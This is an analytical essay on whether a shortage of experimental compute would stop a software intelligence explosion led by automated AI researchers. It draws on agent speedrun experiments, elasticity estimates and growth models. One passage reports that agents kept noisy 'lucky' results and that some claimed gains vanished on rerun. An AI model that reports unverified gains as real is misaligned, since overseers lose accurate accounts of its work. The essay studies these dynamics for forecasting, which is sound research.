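Some parts of the work have a fixed ceiling. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip, and they can't do more than the chip allows. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel runs at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving, so the overall limit depends on how much of the compute goes to parts with low ceilings.

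This could make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes little compute, such as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes a lot, such as in designing new architectures. Progress on the first kind of work would then produce a burst of growth, which would stall once the second kind took up most of the compute, unless AI began to speed that up too.

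### How efficient can learning algorithms become?

There may also be a minimum amount of compute that any algorithm needs to train a model to a given capability. Near that minimum, the compute needed for experiments at a fixed capability would stop falling. Hardly any improvements would be left to find, so the compute needed to find each one would rise steeply.

Available estimates put this limit very far away. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that better software could raise effective compute (the computing power older algorithms would need to get the same result) by about 13 orders of magnitude, or ten-trillion-fold, before reaching its limits. Forethought equates this to about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If efficiency improved 3- to 10-fold a year, roughly the range of past estimates, getting there would take 13 to 27 years.

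These figures have a weak basis, however. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models how far such progress could go. Davidson explained in a comment on it that he estimated the limits by starting from the efficiency of the human brain, asking people how algorithms might improve on it and how large they guessed the gains would be, and having others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider.

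The brain is good evidence that learning can be far more efficient than in today's models, since people learn to speak and reason from much less text. No one knows how far algorithms can go beyond the brain. If the limit were only three orders of magnitude away, the same rates of progress would reach it in three to six years. Without a theory of where the limit lies, we can't use it to predict whether progress will slow soon.

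### What have automated researchers found with small experiments?

AI agents can now run the whole cycle of small experiments, so we can see what happens when research labour becomes cheap. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about one for every 35 experiments. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained 11% faster, an average gain of about half a percent per improvement.

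METR gave agents a harder test by starting six AI models from a speedrun record of March 2026, which people had already spent almost two years improving. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%, which is as much as one or two typical human contributions. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions.

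GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If none of them had made any difference, a test with the usual 5% error rate would still have shown about 16 to be better because of noise. An agent that keeps its best result so far will therefore collect lucky runs along with real improvements. METR removed most of the lucky runs by rerunning every claimed improvement more than 40 times. Those reruns take compute that more research labour can't replace.

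Each extra dollar also gained less as spending rose. For the better models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same speed-up, so moving from $2,000 to $4,000 gained about as much as moving from $1,000 to $2,000. Human contributors' labour cost per 1% improvement, by contrast, stayed roughly constant while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. Agents were cheaper than humans only up to about $2,300 of spending for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents quickly run out of improvements that are easy to find.

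Few of the agents' improvements seemed likely to carry over to other models. The speedrun's maintainer judged roughly 70% of the ideas good enough to accept, but described most of the work as adjusting settings and "less useful for helping out on other models". Some changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss, relied on the contest's exact target.

METR's test is already out of date, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says wastes less effort on dead ends. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a different task, in which the agents had to improve one kind of efficiency at a time while keeping a model's quality above a set standard. Each search could use up to 100 experiments of about 10 minutes on a single chip, or roughly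 17 chip-hours.

The gains were far larger than in the speedrun. The best search cut the training time needed to reach the quality standard from 10 minutes to 3.5, and another cut the computation for each unit of text by more than three-quarters. Better agents may explain some of the difference from METR's results, but the tasks also differed. Chen and colleagues built their tasks on the system from Karpathy's experiment, where the aim is to make a model predict text as well as possible in a fixed time, not to save memory or computation. Their quality standard was slightly lower than what the starting program achieved, so agents could trade a little quality for efficiency. Many of the weaker search methods stopped improving early.

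Chen and colleagues then ran a new search that combined and adapted the discoveries from these searches, and they trained the resulting model for an hour. With the same amount of computation, its training loss was 2.544, against 2.617 for the original program, and it needed 2% fewer bits per byte on new text. The discoveries still worked in a run six times as long, but the model was no larger, so the experiment does not show whether they would help a larger one.

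It is also unclear how many of these ideas were new. Several of the agents' findings resemble published research. In some earlier runs that METR started from a 2024 record, the agents reused later speedrun ideas they had seen in training. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that agents combined and transferred known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the Transformer. METR reviewed the speedrun and found that none of the first four records credited to agents involved a deep new idea, although these records looked much like other recent ones. Reusing known ideas can save a lot of compute in a program that lacks them, but it will help less where researchers have already tried them.

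So far, cheap research labour has not made these experiments more economical. Two leading speedrun contributors told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute, including failed attempts, for 25 records between them. The gains from six of those records averaged 1.6%, which suggests $150 to $200 of compute per 1% gain. Opus 4.8 had used roughly ten times as much per 1% by the time its budget reached $3,300. The human figure leaves out some free and sponsored chips. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since the agents had constant access to 32 chips. One of the contributors paid for much of the compute himself, and he kept the cost down by mostly using one chip and running his tests one after another. METR did not test whether agents would be as frugal if they had to.

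## Could automated researchers escape a fixed supply of compute?

Saving compute matters most when a company cannot get more of it. Better methods would let the company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers could find still better methods. If this loop keeps speeding up AI progress while the stock of hardware stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics think a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the loop early.

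### How low might the ceiling be?

Sceptics think careful planning can get more out of each experiment, but only up to a point, beyond which extra researchers add little. They also think that because people find the easy ideas first, each new idea takes more experiments than the last, so progress would slow down on a fixed supply of compute.

In a post that Forethought quotes, researchers at Epoch AI illustrate this objection using a constant-elasticity production function with compute and research labour as its two inputs. They know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so as an example they use 0.7, which a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they write, an explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation,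 not from R&D* makes the related, broader argument that automating ordinary jobs matters more than automating research.

Tom Davidson reconstructed the calculation in the Forethought note. He took output to be the pace of AI software progress, gave both inputs equal weight and rounded ρ to −0.4. The ceiling is then about 6 times today's pace, however many automated researchers there are and however clever they become. (Without the rounding it is 5.)

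This ceiling limits only the pace, and Davidson says he is not sure where "less than an order of magnitude" comes from. That figure follows if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the growth rate that the same research effort can achieve. A company that jumped to 6 times today's pace would be back at today's pace once efficiency had risen sixfold. If efficiency now triples every year, the company would get there in about nine months, instead of the twenty it would take at today's pace.

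### Why might the ceiling be higher?

Davidson thinks estimates from manufacturing exaggerate the bottleneck. The published values of ρ he had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He expects the ceiling for AI research to be at the upper end of that range or above it.

Davidson relies partly on Jones's argument that long-run elasticities are higher than short-run ones. A laboratory that suddenly had millions of automated researchers would gain little at first, because its methods would still suit a small staff. Then it would find ways of working that use a lot of labour and little compute. Other industries take years or decades to reorganise like this. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could do it in days or weeks, in which case ρ would look close to 0 almost from the start.

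Estimates from manufacturing also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was 6 times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are right, improving researchers without adding more would be enough to reach the ceiling that Davidson derives from Epoch AI's figure.

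Davidson also questions the form of the production function. When ρ is negative, the scarcest input limits output, however plentiful the others are. But a company might have several separate ways to improve AI and need only one of them to take little compute. It could extrapolate from small experiments, design better ones, improve the software through which a model uses tools, or train models on data that other models produce.

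His estimate of ρ depends most on how fast he thinks research could go. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. That leads him to a ρ between −0.2 and 0. The table shows the pace of progress, relative to today's, when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

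| ρ | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

Davidson concludes that the exact value within his range matters little early in an explosion but a great deal later. The results are close with 10 times the labour but already differ threefold with 1,000 times.

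The ceiling depends on the equal weights as much as on ρ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 would be 7.6 instead of 32. Davidson would presumably respond by choosing a ρ closer to 0, because he derives his range for ρ from his judgement of how fast research could go.

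He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40% and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that rise would normally take more than ten years, so progress would have to average more than 10 times today's pace. A ceiling of 6 times today's pace rules this out. At a ρ of −0.2, reaching the required pace takes about 1,000 times as much research labour, even if ideas get no harder to find.

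*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the size of an explosion if one happens. Davidson and Houlden think it would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, measured at the past pace of progress from hardware and software combined. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years at about 20%.

### Could research reorganise in weeks?

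Jones's argument applies to AI only if recipes that need very little compute are common enough, which depends on the curvature of the innovation possibility frontier. Some of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took almost no compute, but most of those only sped up existing calculations. On a given chip, such gains eventually run out.

In Jones's model, producers choose among techniques that many earlier attempts have already produced. Automated researchers would have to develop many of their techniques themselves, because nobody has yet had a reason to work out how a million researchers should share a small amount of experimental compute. Developing these techniques also requires experiments. For example, a laboratory that wants to replace its large training runs with predictions from small ones has to train some large models to check whether the predictions are reliable. Magnusson and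 colleagues trained more than a thousand models to test such predictions for the choice of training data alone.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past advances in which a team at the University of Chicago's XLab found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest ones, and could not simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. Some more modest advances, such as the training method Muon, were exceptions. A shift to research that uses little compute is supposed to overcome a shortage of it, but the shortage could delay that shift if it depends on an advance as big as the Transformer.

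Training runs also take time, and fast thinking does not shorten them. Suppose each round of reorganisation takes four weeks of planning and programming, followed by two weeks of training. Researchers who work 100 times as fast would cut each round from six weeks to just over two. Ten rounds would take almost five months instead of fourteen. Davidson's "days or weeks" is realistic only if the reorganisation needs very few rounds or very short runs.

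His point about alternative routes is stronger, since a single success would be enough. But a substitute has to do the whole job, as synthetic nitrogen did. A route that takes little compute but stops after a tenfold improvement would only delay the bottleneck. Progress could continue if another route had opened by then, so the number of routes matters as well as the quality of the best one.

Even if the long-run elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is exactly 1, the compute bottleneck only erodes. Progress then has no ceiling, but more compute would still speed it up. Removing the bottleneck would require an elasticity above 1.

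Davidson describes a way to remove the bottleneck in principle, which he credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company with enough automated researchers could have them simulate its experiments by doing the arithmetic of a neural network in their heads. He presents this only as a proof that labour can fully replace experimental compute. But automated researchers also run on chips, and they would need far more computation to work through an experiment in thought than a chip needs to run it. If total hardware is fixed, the bottleneck would move from the chips that run experiments to the chips that run researchers.

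### What do the companies' own choices suggest?

Instead of borrowing an elasticity from manufacturing, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies reacted as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company minimises its costs, its ratio of compute to staff follows

ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. They compared each company with itself over time, so lasting differences between companies do not affect the result.

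Compute became much cheaper, and the companies raised their compute per employee by proportionally more than its relative price fell. This produces the estimate of 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

Their other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they define as research compute divided by training compute. The price of one experiment is the price of compute times the size of the largest runs. Those runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher.

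In both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, staff took a falling share of research spending. Compute's share rose as it got cheaper, which implies an elasticity of substitution above 1, while the share spent on near-frontier experiments rose as they got more expensive, which implies an elasticity below 1. Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Variation | Elasticity with total research compute | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
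|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences linked to local pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

An elasticity cannot be negative, so the values in the last column are effectively zero, with some error. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be 1 or slightly higher.

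Each version has a serious flaw. Because Whitfill and Wu assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot. Such a ratio did change between the Allen Institute for AI's two families of models.

The version with total compute doesn't account for better algorithms, which also make experiments cheaper. If the relative price of compute fell by 30% a year and compute per employee rose by 77%, in continuous rates, the elasticity would be about 2.6. If better algorithms also doubled or tripled what each unit of compute could do every year, correcting for this would add roughly 100 percentage points to both the fall in price and the rise in compute per employee. The elasticity would then be 177 divided by 130, or about 1.4, which is closer to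 1.

A direct test would be more informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

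### What if better algorithms also stretch the compute?

A constant-elasticity function describes how much progress a company gets from given inputs at one moment, but an explosion depends on how improvements accumulate over time. Whitfill and Wu therefore put their function into a growth model where new improvements are proportional to A^φ, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If φ (phi) is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find.

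If the elasticity is below 1, their model produces an explosion only when φ is above 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human team would keep accelerating, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition is φ + λ > 1, which is much easier to satisfy. Here λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to research effort.

But this model holds the supply of experiments fixed. An alternative lets better algorithms stretch both the experimental compute C and the compute N on which automated researchers run:

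dA/dt = constant × A^φ × (A^κ × C)^α × (A^δ × N)^β

Here κ (kappa) measures how much better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs, and δ (delta) how much they increase the supply of research labour. The exponents α and β measure how strongly progress responds to each input. With C and N fixed, everything except A is constant, and progress accelerates if

φ + ακ + βδ > 1

Suppose φ is 0.2, α is 0.4, β is 0.5 and δ is 1. If κ is 1, the sum is 1.1 and progress accelerates. If κ is 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and progress slows down. Whether there is an explosion then depends on how quickly researchers learn to save experimental compute.

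This model seems to avoid the dispute over the elasticity, but multiplying powers of the inputs is the Cobb-Douglas form, which sets the elasticity to 1. To drop that assumption, one can put a constant-elasticity function F inside the growth model:

dA/dt = constant × A^φ × F(A^κ × C, A^δ × N)^λ

When the elasticity is below 1, the input that grows more slowly eventually sets the pace, so the condition becomes

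φ + λ × (the smaller of κ and δ) > 1

An explosion is therefore possible even at an elasticity of 0, provided that experiments get cheaper fast enough to keep raising the ceiling.

If useful experiments have to stay at a fixed fraction of the largest training run, κ is 0 and the condition returns to φ > 1. A laboratory could avoid this by testing ideas on models of fixed capability, but only as long as results on those models still predict which ideas will help much better ones.

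### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop without knowing the elasticity. They multiply three effects, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. On this scale, the third effect is about 6.5, so one more unit of capability has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One unit is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

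The actual gain is estimated at about 9% per unit of capability. In February 2025, there was no clear gain in productivity from AI. Capability had risen by 16 units since then when engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them about 4 times as productive. A 9% gain per unit, compounded over 16 units, gives about that fourfold increase. Reaching the threshold of 15% per unit would have required a more than ninefold increase over the same period.

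Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also refers to people's own tasks, and an engineer who writes code 4 times as fast still waits just as long for an experiment to finish. But 9% is an average over a period when the gain per unit was probably rising, so the current value could be higher. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but may become so soon.

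Some of the recent gains could save compute as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. A researcher who chooses better ideas to test needs fewer tests to find one that works.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* identifies two conditions for the loop. Running AI has to take less and less compute, so that fixed hardware supports a fast-growing number of automated researchers. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they do not delay the rest of the work. The slower of these two processes determines the overall pace.

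For the first condition, Tadepalli compares the annual growth in AI's efficiency at a given task (about 2.5-fold) with that of research staff (about 2.4-fold). The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates is 1.07, and an explosion requires more than 1. For the second condition, he uses METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI models complete half the time. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. After he removes the part of this trend that came from more training compute, the ratio is 3.45, well above 1.

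Both figures are very uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, AI took over tasks fast enough but did not become efficient enough to run. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The result depends mainly on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

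The compute in this model runs automated researchers. Experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, "appears nowhere in the model". If it were another essential input with an elasticity below 1, by the same logic an explosion would also require the number of useful experiments per chip to grow by more than 2.4-fold a year. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale, at most 1.5-fold a year, are well below that threshold, while the 2.8-fold estimate for pretraining in general is slightly above it. Adding a condition can only lower the share of draws that end in an explosion, so 49% is too high if experiments are essential.

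### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Plentiful compute would not guarantee an explosion either. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models overlook how hard it is to divide research among many workers. Most models allow for some duplication of effort but still assume that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably several times over.

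He proposes that useful research effort is limited either by the researchers and equipment available or by the methods for dividing and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. He calls these methods parallelization technology. If they improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly but still faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If they improve only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without starting an explosion.

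AI research takes time partly because each step of a training run depends on the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they do not remove the wait for each one to finish. Faster chips would shorten that wait, as would methods that reach the same result in fewer steps, so some ways of saving compute also save time.

The other part is coordination. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share their code and results instantly, so Trammell expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which he describes as a large one-time gain. Copies also tend to have the same blind spots, which makes a thousand of them less useful than a thousand different researchers. Companies may eventually be able to train more varied models.

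Trammell acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how large these effects are. He suggests giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Also varying the amount of compute could show whether a group had stalled for lack of coordination or for lack of experiments.

### Is compute already holding agents back?

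Research labour is starting to become plentiful at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, which has the same main title, puts that figure at $2,400.

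Agents complete many research tasks by themselves, but with uneven success. In October they finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. Checking runs could save experimental compute if agents notice failures sooner than people do. High-level planning, which includes choosing what to test, made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output in the September report.

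The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August. But the supply of compute had grown significantly since 2025, so the record isn't good evidence that labour can get more experiments from a fixed supply of compute. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

An episode in August suggests compute was already scarce. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to those models in the reinforcement learning work it tracked fell by 59% within a week. Researchers quickly shifted chips to other uses, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If compute had been plentiful, more of the chips would probably have stood idle. This does not show how much progress an extra chip would have brought.

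Compute is still growing, so the fixed supply in the argument about explosions is an assumption, not a forecast. In the constant-elasticity model, the ceiling on the pace of research rises in proportion to the supply of compute, so tripling compute would raise a ceiling of 6 times today's pace to 18 times. The ceiling would not rise if research depends on near-frontier experiments and the compute used in the largest training runs also triples.

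However, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) write in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that it is unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. In their model, investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in compute slows the growth of AI capabilities in proportion. Because the model assumes that a software-only explosion cannot happen, it cannot test whether one is possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite local opposition as one thing that could slow this growth in compute, since it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

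The assumption of fixed hardware is most realistic over short periods. Companies need years to build chip factories and power plants, while an explosion in Davidson's sense takes less than a year. If AI progress speeds up more gradually, higher revenue can pay for more chips, and automated researchers would not be limited to a fixed supply.
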